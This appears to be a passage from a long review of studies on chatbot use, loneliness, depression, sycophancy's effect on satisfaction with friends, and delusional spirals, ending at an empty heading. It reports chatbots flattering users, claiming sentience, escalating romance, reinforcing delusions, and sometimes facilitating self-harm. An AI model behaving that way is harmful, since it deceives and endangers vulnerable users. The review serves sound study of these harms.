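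The classifiers only detect what people write, so they can't measure how people are doing. Someone who often mentions being lonely may be getting worse, or may be getting over a bereavement with some help from ChatGPT. OpenAI also knew too little about users' lives to separate the chatbot's influence from that of other events, which is one reason it ran a trial as well.

### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked), which made nine conditions. They measured loneliness, socialising with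 real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

In the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect. The first version, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time.

That adjustment for time is a problem because the voices made people use the chatbot for longer. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares unusually keen users of text with typical users of the engaging voice. Keen users may differ from typical ones in how lonely they are, so this partly undoes the random assignment.

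Participants as a whole finished the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Another weakness is that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who stayed may have got on better with ChatGPT than those who left.

### Why the link with heavy use does not show which came first

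Participants could use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, and those who spent more time on it were lonelier and more dependent, socialised less and reported more problematic use. The link was strongest for dependence (a regression coefficient of 0.10) and weakest for loneliness (0.03). Phang and colleagues also divided participants into tenths by total time. They reported significant changes in socialising, dependence and problematic use among the heaviest users, but did not report a significant change in loneliness.

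"Heavy" users were also heavy only relative to others in the trial. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the most frequent user averaged under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who chat for hours.

The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use. A participant whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this cannot account for a later break-up. For dependence and problematic use, the starting scores came from the end of the first week, when the chatbot might already have had some effect.

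Adjusting for initial loneliness also works imperfectly because no questionnaire measures loneliness exactly. Suppose that the chatbot has no effect, that nobody's true loneliness changes, and that lonelier people use the chatbot somewhat more, with a correlation *r* of 0.25. Suppose also that 88% of the variation in questionnaire scores reflects true loneliness (ρ = 0.88) and the rest is noise. The adjusted analysis will still link heavier use to greater loneliness at the end, with a standardised coefficient of:

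r√ρ(1 − ρ) / (1 − r²ρ) ≈ 0.03

The assumptions are only illustrative, and the trial's coefficient may not be on the same scale. But a link this weak could arise even if the chatbot had no effect.

People who want an emotional conversation may choose to speak to ChatGPT rather than type, which could make voice look more emotionally powerful than it is. In a preliminary sample of everyday conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to text or voice, ChatGPT's own replies showed such signs more often in text than in either voice. The trial's assigned topics may account for part of the difference between the two results.

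### A chatbot, a stranger and a diary

Other trials compared chatbots with alternatives. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting another first-year student, texting a chatbot called Sam or writing a short daily journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to give the consistent support that relationship research recommends.

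In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Texting the chatbot was no more effective than writing one sentence a day. Students had to send at least one message a day. Gizmodo's *Lonely people are better off texting strangers than messaging a chatbot* reports that they exchanged about eight to ten on average, whether with a person or the chatbot, so the amount of contact probably does not explain the result.

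Comparing Sam with a journal is a better test of a chatbot's lasting benefit than comparing it with doing nothing. But with about 100 students in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around *d* = 0.4, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Sam could have been slightly better or worse than the journal without the trial detecting it.

The human partner also offered the possibility of friendship in person, which better replies could not. The pairs had already met briefly, and a new student short of friends might hope to meet the other person again. This is an advantage of human contact, but it makes the result less relevant to someone housebound or awake at three in the morning. A university could pair up its new students quite cheaply, but nobody can do the same for every lonely person.

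In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) also found little change. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, but this trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

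Chatbots built for treatment may work differently. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* describes a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth researchers, in which users' symptoms fell by a clinically significant amount. The result is encouraging for people who need treatment, but it does not show that regular chats with a general-purpose assistant make people less lonely.

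### People follow the advice but feel no better for it

Regular users also ask chatbots for advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. The researchers contacted participants again two to three weeks later.

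By then, 76% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of those who had talked about hobbies. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the rate from 74% to 78%. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice when the chatbot had flattered them.

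Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, by 0.09 on a combined wellbeing score. At follow-up, the difference was 0.02 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers found no evidence that the advice had caused harm, even among a smaller group. About 6% to 8% of people developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, whatever they had talked about.

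The trial is weaker evidence on whether following the advice helped. People who followed advice about a problem had improved by 0.11 more at follow-up than people who did not, though those who followed advice about a hobby showed at least as large a gain. Even if the advice caused that 0.11, it would have raised the problem group's average by only about 0.02 relative to the hobby group's (0.16 × 0.11), because the share of people who followed advice was only 16 percentage points higher in the problem group. The margin of error was more than twice that, so the trial could not reliably detect such a small effect. It better supports the conclusion that one conversation about a problem did people no more lasting good than one about a hobby.

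This study shows that a chatbot can influence what people do without making them noticeably happier. The user in the quarrel, for example, might write to the friend as the chatbot suggested and feel no better three weeks later. But the study did not test regular use, and it had no comparison group without a chatbot.

### What companion-app users report

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025). The app lets people talk to invented characters, including friends, mentors and romantic partners. Only 12% of respondents gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. People often seem to find companionship in an app they opened for entertainment.

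Respondents with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and were more willing to tell chatbots personal things. People who used chatbots for companionship also reported lower wellbeing. This held whether the researchers identified companionship use from people's main reason, their descriptions of the relationship or the chat histories that 237 respondents donated.

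More intense use of chatbots in general was associated with higher wellbeing in the survey. The researchers' measure of intensity included both time spent and how emotionally connected people felt to their chatbots.

Zhang and colleagues describe the link between companionship and low wellbeing as stronger when use was more intense. Among people who mainly wanted something other than companionship, wellbeing rose by 0.30 with each standard deviation of intensity. Among those who mainly wanted companionship, it barely changed (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The gap between the groups therefore grew with intensity, even though more intense use did not go with lower wellbeing in the companionship group.

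Self-disclosure was more clearly linked to lower wellbeing. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, wellbeing was about 0.30 lower for each additional standard deviation of disclosure. Opening up to a chatbot might do harm, but people in crisis also have more to disclose, and 18% of the most revealing conversations concerned suicidal thoughts. Both patterns come from the 12% of people (about 133) who chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and neither was statistically significant when the researchers classified people by how they described their chatbots.

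The survey found no evidence that using chatbots for companionship makes up for a lack of friends. People with smaller social networks had lower wellbeing, and the gap was about the same whether or not they used chatbots for companionship. However, network size made less difference to the wellbeing of people who used chatbots intensively. The researchers suggest that intensive use may weaken the benefits of friendship, but the results could also mean that it helps people with few friends more than it helps people with many.

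Stanford HAI announced the publication of Zhang and colleagues' paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a stronger claim than the data support. Only one of the six questions in the wellbeing score was about loneliness, and participants answered just once. The researchers accept that low wellbeing may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots.

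### Depression and loneliness in larger surveys

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) covered 20,847 people, about 10% of whom used AI every day. On a 27-point scale of depressive symptoms, people who used it once a day scored 1.1 points higher than people who never used it, after adjustment for age, income and similar factors. Those who used it several times a day scored 0.9 points higher. If AI use were causing the symptoms, we might expect the heaviest users to score highest, but the two figures are too close to settle whether it is.

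Daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, which corresponds to roughly 31% of daily users compared with 26% of other people. The link was strongest at ages 45 to 64 and not significant among 18- to 24-year-olds, even though the paper's summary refers to "younger users". Of the three purposes the survey asked about (personal, work and school), only personal use was significantly linked to symptoms. This could be because personal conversations do harm or because unhappy people seek them out.

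*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), by the same team, tested whether frequent use predicts later symptoms. It imitated an experiment by taking earlier waves of the survey and weighting the data to make frequent and infrequent users as comparable as possible at the start. At follow-up, people who had used AI at least several times a week scored 0.18 points lower for depression than infrequent users, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. This makes it unlikely that frequent use raised symptoms by a full point on average. However, only 16% of the original respondents returned, and few people in 2024 may have been using AI for company.

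*Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, shows how misleading such links can be. It reports that students who used AI for companionship had slightly more depressive symptoms, but so did those who used it for writing or programming, and those links were a little stronger. The stronger links are more likely to reflect deadlines than greater harm from using AI for these tasks.

Gallup's survey of 15- to 22-year-olds, described at the start, bears more directly on loneliness. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Most evidently had someone to talk to, so it is too simple to say that AI just takes the place of missing friends. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it cannot show whether the loneliness came before the AI use.

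### Which comes first over a year

The 12-month study mentioned earlier, which found that loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other, is better suited to that question. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the trial with the student texters, surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia every four months. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

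Folk and Dunn's results depend on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that only 979 of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey answered all four, and that Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

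The claim that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore better supported than the reverse. A study of Chinese adolescents, cited in the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, also found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worse mental health. But an event between surveys, such as a move to a new city, could have increased both chatbot use and isolation.

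### The studies side by side

| Study | Length | Chatbot | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Randomised** | | | | |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Supportive chatbot | Human peer; journal | Loneliness fell only with a peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Companion | Word games | No significant effect on social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | ChatGPT | Other versions of ChatGPT | No significant effect on loneliness |
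| Luettgau and colleagues | One chat, 2–3 week follow-up | GPT-4o giving advice | GPT-4o discussing hobbies | No lasting difference in wellbeing |
| **Not randomised** | | | | |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | ChatGPT | Lighter users | Heavier users slightly lonelier and more dependent |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | Any, for social purposes | People who used chatbots less | More isolation on one measure, no loss of connection on another |
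| Zhang and colleagues | One survey | Character.AI | Users with other aims | Lower wellbeing with companionship use |
| Perlis and colleagues | One survey | Any AI | People who never used AI | Slightly more depressive symptoms |
| Gallup | One survey | AI used as a friend | Other young people | More loneliness |

The short experiments in which chatbots relieved loneliness are consistent with the student trial, because relief during a conversation can fade by the next day. ChatGPT users became less lonely on average over a month, though there was no proper comparison for this change. That result is also compatible with heavier users being lonelier, which is a difference between people rather than a change over time. Kirk and colleagues' null result for warmth fits the other randomised findings, because all of them came from comparing one chatbot with another.

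Answers to Folk and Dunn's single question suggest that social use leaves people somewhat more isolated, but their broader measure does not. No trial has lasted long enough to resolve this disagreement, and those that compared chatbots with another activity were too small to detect a slight effect. On current evidence, a large average effect on loneliness within a month looks unlikely in either direction, but a small one that builds up over a year is quite possible.

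### What would settle the direction of cause

Researchers would need to change how much people use chatbots rather than which chatbot they use. They cannot easily force anyone to chat for an hour a day, but they could recruit regular users and randomly choose half of them to receive a daily limit or a reminder to stop. If the two groups then differed in loneliness, the effect of each minute of use would be:

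(difference in average loneliness) / (difference in average daily minutes)

This works only if the reminder affects loneliness by changing chatbot use and in no other way. A reminder that suggested ringing a friend would spoil the test, because the phone call might help by itself. The trial would also have to be large. If a limit changed the behaviour of only half the people who received it, an effect of *d* = 0.2 among them would shrink to 0.1 across the whole group, and the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group instead of 390.

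Researchers could test the other direction, whether loneliness drives chatbot use, by reducing loneliness and seeing whether use changes. One way, based on Li and colleagues' student pairs, would be to give every new student at a university access to the same chatbot and randomly assign half of them to text a fellow student each day. If those students became less lonely and then used the chatbot less for company, that would be good evidence that loneliness drives use, although texting also takes up time they might have spent on the chatbot. Comparing their use after the texting ended would help separate the two explanations.

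## Does an agreeable chatbot change how people see their friends and family?

A person can see friends as often as before and enjoy it less. The user in the quarrel might ring another friend about the cancelled weekend and hear "Did you ask what happened?", a fair question but a disappointing one after the chatbot's instant sympathy. In what Ibrahim and colleagues call a relational account of sycophancy, a chatbot's effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge human company. Over time, users might lose interest in the people who could have corrected the chatbot's bad advice.

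### Why effort might matter

According to the intimacy process model, intimacy grows when one person reveals something personal and the other responds with understanding and care, which encourages the first person to reveal more. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of relationship research, argues that chatbots can set off the same process. It describes a three-week study in which people disclosed more to a chatbot and felt closer to it when it made disclosures of its own.

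Feeling understood by a friend usually takes more work, because the user has to explain the situation, listen in return and risk an unwelcome answer. Perry, the psychologist who values human empathy partly for the effort it takes, defends these difficulties in a *Science* commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026). She told Scientific American that friction feels bad "but we learn from it", and that people who receive distorted feedback become less able to navigate the real social world.

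Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) extend the argument to loneliness in *Against frictionless AI*. They compare loneliness to hunger or pain because it motivates people to ring an old friend, accept an invitation or put up with a difficult conversation. A chatbot that soothes loneliness may also remove that motivation. Bloom and Inzlicht also defend AI empathy as a source of comfort. The two positions are compatible, because a chatbot can comfort people and still make them less likely to reach out to others.

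Zohar and colleagues accept that there can be too much friction and that some people have little to gain from it. They think it would be cruel to deny a companion chatbot to an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends, and worry more about adolescents who are still learning to form relationships. Their evidence that moderate difficulty is best comes from research on effort and meaning, so it does not show how much friction is good for a friendship.

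### What people want from friends and get from chatbots

Ibrahim and colleagues first asked 228 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important it would be to receive various kinds of support from a particular person close to them, and others did the same for an AI. In a separate experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and rated the support it gave.

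| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI (*d*) | Sycophantic chatbot rated higher than neutral one (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty: confidence about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational: practical advice and new perspectives | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

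The sycophantic chatbot did best on the kinds of support that people mainly want from friends and family, and it was no more informative than the neutral one. The result for esteem is unsurprising, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to affirm people and then asked them whether it had validated them, but the result for emotional support is more meaningful. The second experiment compared only two chatbots with each other, so it cannot show that either supports people as well as a friend does.

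### Expecting more effort from a friend

In the third experiment, 592 people described a situation and named the friend, partner or relative they would normally ask about it. They discussed the situation with one of the two chatbots, then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Users of the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make the person understand (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough (*d* = 0.27).

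Both effects were small, and slightly larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

Nobody in the experiment went on to have the conversation, so people may be wrong about how it would have gone. Feeling that one has talked enough can also be good, since a user who has calmed down may spare a friend an hour of complaints about something trivial. But if the friend knew why the weekend fell through, the user misses the explanation.

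### Three weeks of agreement

The researchers randomly assigned the three-week trial's 1,364 participants to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal dilemma in each of 12 sessions, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions. Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family.

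People generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues describe users of the sycophantic chatbot as nearly as likely to seek advice from it as from people close to them. The difference appeared early and persisted, with little sign that it grew with use. Participants were also rating a chatbot that the researchers had paid them to consult, and such ratings are weaker evidence than observing whom they turned to in a crisis.

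Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one. Both groups were fairly satisfied. The 0.19-point difference is equivalent to 19 in every 100 people answering one point lower and everyone else answering the same.

One version of the paper gives effect sizes of *d* = 0.33 for the preference for advice and 0.26 for satisfaction. These look too large for their *p*-values (0.034 and 0.022). With roughly 340 people in each group, those *p*-values fit effects of about 0.2, in line with the smaller figures given earlier.

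### What stayed the same

People who used the sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with others as people who used the neutral one, and were no less humble about their own opinions. There was no significant difference in how well the two groups felt other people understood them, although the estimate was slightly lower with the sycophantic chatbot and a small drop remains possible. Users of the sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves significantly more favourably either, whether they compared themselves with the average person or with people they knew.

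These results count against the idea that three weeks of flattery makes people withdraw from their friends or become conceited. Of the four main outcomes the researchers named before the trial, only the preference for advice changed. The other three were humility, flattering self-comparisons and feeling understood by people.

The lack of change is also compatible with the relational account. If a chatbot raises people's standards without affecting their friends' behaviour, people could feel as well understood as before, see their friends as often and still be less satisfied. The account predicts less clearly that feeling understood by the chatbot would benefit people. Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the three weeks, but this did not make them feel closer to other people or happier overall than users of the other chatbots.

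### Whether higher standards explain the drop in satisfaction

To test their explanation, Ibrahim and colleagues used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect works through an intermediate step. Participants felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, but only by 0.13 points with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 0.56 with the neutral one. The researchers estimated that this narrower gap accounted for 0.079 of the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction, or 41%. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not explain the difference by itself. They conclude that satisfaction fell because the chatbot came so close to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did.

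This is weaker evidence than the difference in satisfaction. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, so the groups should have been similar to begin with, but they could not randomly assign how understood people felt. Someone who had a bad week with their family might feel less understood by people and less satisfied with other people's company, whichever chatbot they used.

The gap is especially hard to interpret because it combines two ratings. People who feel well understood by their friends tend to have both a wide gap and a satisfying social life. The sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap mainly by making people feel better understood by AI. A mediation analysis could therefore link the chatbot to the gap, and the gap to satisfaction, even if feeling understood by AI had no effect on satisfaction. That would also explain why feeling understood by the chatbot did not account for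 the result when the researchers analysed it separately.

The analysis of advice-seeking has a similar problem. The researchers attributed 59% of the chatbot's effect to feeling understood, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to feeling good. These figures total 141%, so they must overlap, and the analysis cannot show which of the three mattered.

Bad advice might also explain the lower satisfaction. The sycophantic chatbot gave more self-focused and less considerate advice than the others, and its users reported stronger intentions to act on it. Following such advice might have made their conversations with friends worse, even if they expected no more from those friends than before. A single conversation did not make people blame the other person more, but that finding does not cover the effects of acting on several weeks of advice. The neutral chatbot may instead have improved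 people's social lives. The group without a chatbot did not answer the weekly questions, so there is no baseline for telling whether satisfaction fell among users of the sycophantic chatbot or rose among users of the neutral one.

### How much weight a small effect can bear

Ibrahim and colleagues had announced in advance that they would examine satisfaction with social contact, but as an exploratory measure rather than one of their main tests. A trial with many measures is likely to produce some differences by chance. For example, if a chatbot had no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, there would still be about a 20% chance that at least one would have a *p*-value of 0.022 or lower. The researchers adjusted for comparing several chatbots, but apparently not for the full number of outcomes they measured.

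They respond to the objection that the effects are small by noting that chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so small effects on individuals can add up. They also found that the main effects were no stronger among people with weak social networks or high trust in AI advice, which suggests that the effects are not confined to an unusual group.

The argument from scale is sound if the effect is real, but a large number of users is not evidence that it is. Most users also seek personal advice far less often than the participants, who discussed a dilemma four times a week. The result for satisfaction is a good reason to run another trial with satisfaction as the main outcome, but it is too uncertain on its own to support the claim that chatbots are making people in general less content with their friends.

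### What happens when people stop using AI

An agreeable chatbot could also affect relationships by replacing conversations with people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking access. This is close to the experiment on daily limits proposed earlier.

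People who stopped for two weeks saw others in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported. Their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the other group, and the difference was still there two weeks after the ban ended. Their satisfaction with social interactions also rose slightly more, but this difference was not statistically significant.

This pattern is almost the reverse of the one in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, where satisfaction differed between groups but time with others did not. Much of this is because the two studies made different comparisons. Groups that talk to a chatbot for the same number of sessions have similar amounts of time left for friends, while people who lose access to AI have to do something else. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Since 84% of participants mainly used ChatGPT for productivity,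 even a chatbot that never flattered anyone might displace some human contact.

Zhao and colleagues' results have their own weaknesses. Participants knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. About 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 14% of the two-week group, so the people who remained may have differed between the groups. The two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the one-day group could earn less than $6.

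Evidence on companion chatbots points in the same direction. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that more intense use at the later survey was associated with less in-person contact, and through that with very slightly lower wellbeing. But the study didn't assign how much people used the chatbot, so people who were already seeing less of their friends may have turned to it.

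### Chatbots that help people talk to each other

Some chatbots are meant to prepare people to handle their relationships better. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) tested Amanda, a chatbot that acted as a relationship therapist. It was instructed to validate people's feelings, but also to ask questions and hold back advice until it understood the problem. They randomly assigned 258 people with a specific relationship problem either to talk to Amanda or to write about a conflict from the viewpoint of a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone.

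Two weeks later, both groups reported better communication, less distress about the problem and slightly higher relationship satisfaction. Amanda did no better than the writing task overall. There was no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have come from quarrels resolving on their own. Still, the results don't suggest that a session with a validating chatbot makes people less satisfied with their partners.

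A chatbot can also give people practice at supporting someone else. In an experiment reported in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people tried to comfort an AI that played someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a relative with cancer. Some received personal feedback from an AI coach between conversations. About 22% of this group improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of people who practised without feedback and 9% of those who watched short training videos. The coached group asked more questions, acknowledged feelings more and gave less unwanted advice.

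These skills would help a friend who is listening to a long complaint. But nobody tested whether participants became better at comforting real friends. A language model scored the conversations, though human raters also tended to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Kumar and colleagues do show that the same technology can be used to get people to make an effort rather than to spare them from it.

In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples who used a chatbot together often described it as a neutral facilitator that helped them see each other's perspective. Using it together avoids a one-sided story, since both people can correct it. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) interviewed people who use AI to decide what to say to others. About half saw little or no effect on their relationships. The rest said it helped, and they tended to use it less over time, perhaps because they had learned what they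 needed.

### What a longer trial should measure

A longer trial should last at least several months and have satisfaction with social contact as a main outcome, measured every week in all groups, including people without a chatbot. Short daily surveys, like those Zhao and colleagues used, could record whom participants spoke to and for how long without relying on their memory of a whole week.

The trial should also include the friends. After a participant discussed a dilemma with a chosen friend, both could rate how well the conversation went and how much effort it took. If participants with a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied but their friends noticed no change, that would suggest the chatbot had raised the participants' standards. If the friends also found the conversations worse, participants had probably started to behave differently, for example by listening less or refusing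 to apologise.

Finally, the researchers could take the chatbot away and keep asking about satisfaction for another month. A standard based on recent comparison should fall again once the chatbot is gone, but a friendship that had suffered from months of bad advice might take much longer to recover.

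## Are delusional cases an extreme of ordinary use?

Most public attention has gone to people who lost touch with reality during long chatbot conversations. Some became convinced that they had made a scientific breakthrough, others that the chatbot was conscious or that someone was watching them. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. The user in the quarrel is not delusional, since one call from the friend might change their mind. But both cases involve an agreeable chatbot, so researchers disagree about whether the severe cases are an extreme form of an effect that everyone experiences or need a separate explanation.

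### The feedback loop

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) make the main argument that delusional cases are continuous with ordinary use in *Technological folie à deux*. A *folie à deux* is a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In the chatbot version, a user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, which tends to agree, treats it as plausible. The user takes this as confirmation from a neutral source and states the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot's next reply is based on the conversation so far, including this firmer statement, which makes stronger agreement more likely. The user's belief that the chatbot cares can grow in the same way.

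Dohnány and colleagues tested this in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker whose team had gone to lunch without them, and another played the chatbot. More paranoid messages from either side predicted more paranoid replies from the other. No people took part, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses real chatbot conversations with people who developed delusions. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. This supports a feedback loop between user and chatbot in these cases, but it cannot show whether the same loop operates in other users.

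A simple calculation shows how one process could have very different results. Suppose a chatbot's first reply raises a user's confidence by one unit, and each later round adds *g* times as much as the round before. The total rise is:

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

The rise levels off at 1.25 units if *g* is 0.2, at 2 units if *g* is 0.5 and at 10 units if *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, it never levels off. The value of *g* might depend on how agreeable the chatbot is, how much weight the user gives to its agreement and how often other people disagree. The same loop could therefore make most people slightly surer of themselves and a few people much surer. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to affect the wider population "in more subtle ways", but they accept that nobody knows how common it is.

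### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some answered a public survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. Their logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 each, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o.

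The researchers read samples of the logs and listed 28 behaviours, or codes, such as a user expressing isolation or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. A Gemini model then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each relevant code, and the researchers counted a score above a set cutoff as a match. In a check of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. It was less reliable on some sensitive codes. When the researchers read all 133 messages it had flagged as expressing violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82.

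Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages according to one part of the paper, and in more than 80% according to another. Both figures include messages that summarised what the user had said, as a good listener might. More worryingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to users or their ideas, and 21.2% presented the chatbot as sentient.

Romantic messages tended to cluster. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely to do so within its next few messages, and about four times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages. Affection may have kept people talking, or people inclined to have long conversations may have been more affectionate.

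The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56% of messages expressing suicidal thoughts, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10% of them.

### What a sample selected for harm cannot show

Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusions, and they had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. If those users received just as much flattery, the amount of flattery would not explain who developed delusions. We also cannot tell from the logs how often ordinary users encounter these behaviours. Moore was suitably cautious in an interview with Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

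The worst moments in a chat log exaggerate how a chatbot usually behaves, even with the same user. A later study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), took passages from 18 users' logs, replayed each conversation up to a user's message and had various models write the next reply. The original replies had shown the delusion-related behaviours being tested 86% of the time. When GPT-4o, which had written most of those replies, answered the same messages again, its rate was 50%. The researchers expected a drop because they had deliberately picked harmful passages.

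GPT-5.4 showed these behaviours in 16% of replies and a version of Grok 4.20 in about 70%, so the choice of chatbot still matters a lot. Each extra 100 messages of earlier conversation raised GPT-5.4's rate by about 4 percentage points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. This gradual increase fits the argument that delusional cases are an extreme of ordinary use, but the test measured only what chatbots wrote, not what users came to believe.

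### Illness, sleep and isolation

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports of harm sent to the Human Line Project, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that delusions were present in 102 of the reports. Half of these described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs.

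About a third of all the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. This is probably an underestimate, because the form for relatives did not ask about diagnoses, and only 9% of the reports made by someone else mentioned one. Among people who described their own experience, 55% reported an earlier diagnosis, but only 8% reported a psychotic disorder.

The reports also mentioned isolation (57%) and loss of sleep (16%), either of which could be a cause or a result. Going without sleep can bring on psychotic symptoms, but needing less sleep can also be an early sign of mania. A chatbot could contribute to a crisis by keeping someone up all night, even without strengthening any belief.

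Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that users' vulnerabilities and habits interact with chatbots' sycophancy and false statements. If they are right, an agreeable chatbot could contribute substantially to a vulnerable person's delusions but have almost no effect on someone who sleeps well and sees friends.

### Nobody knows how common the cases are

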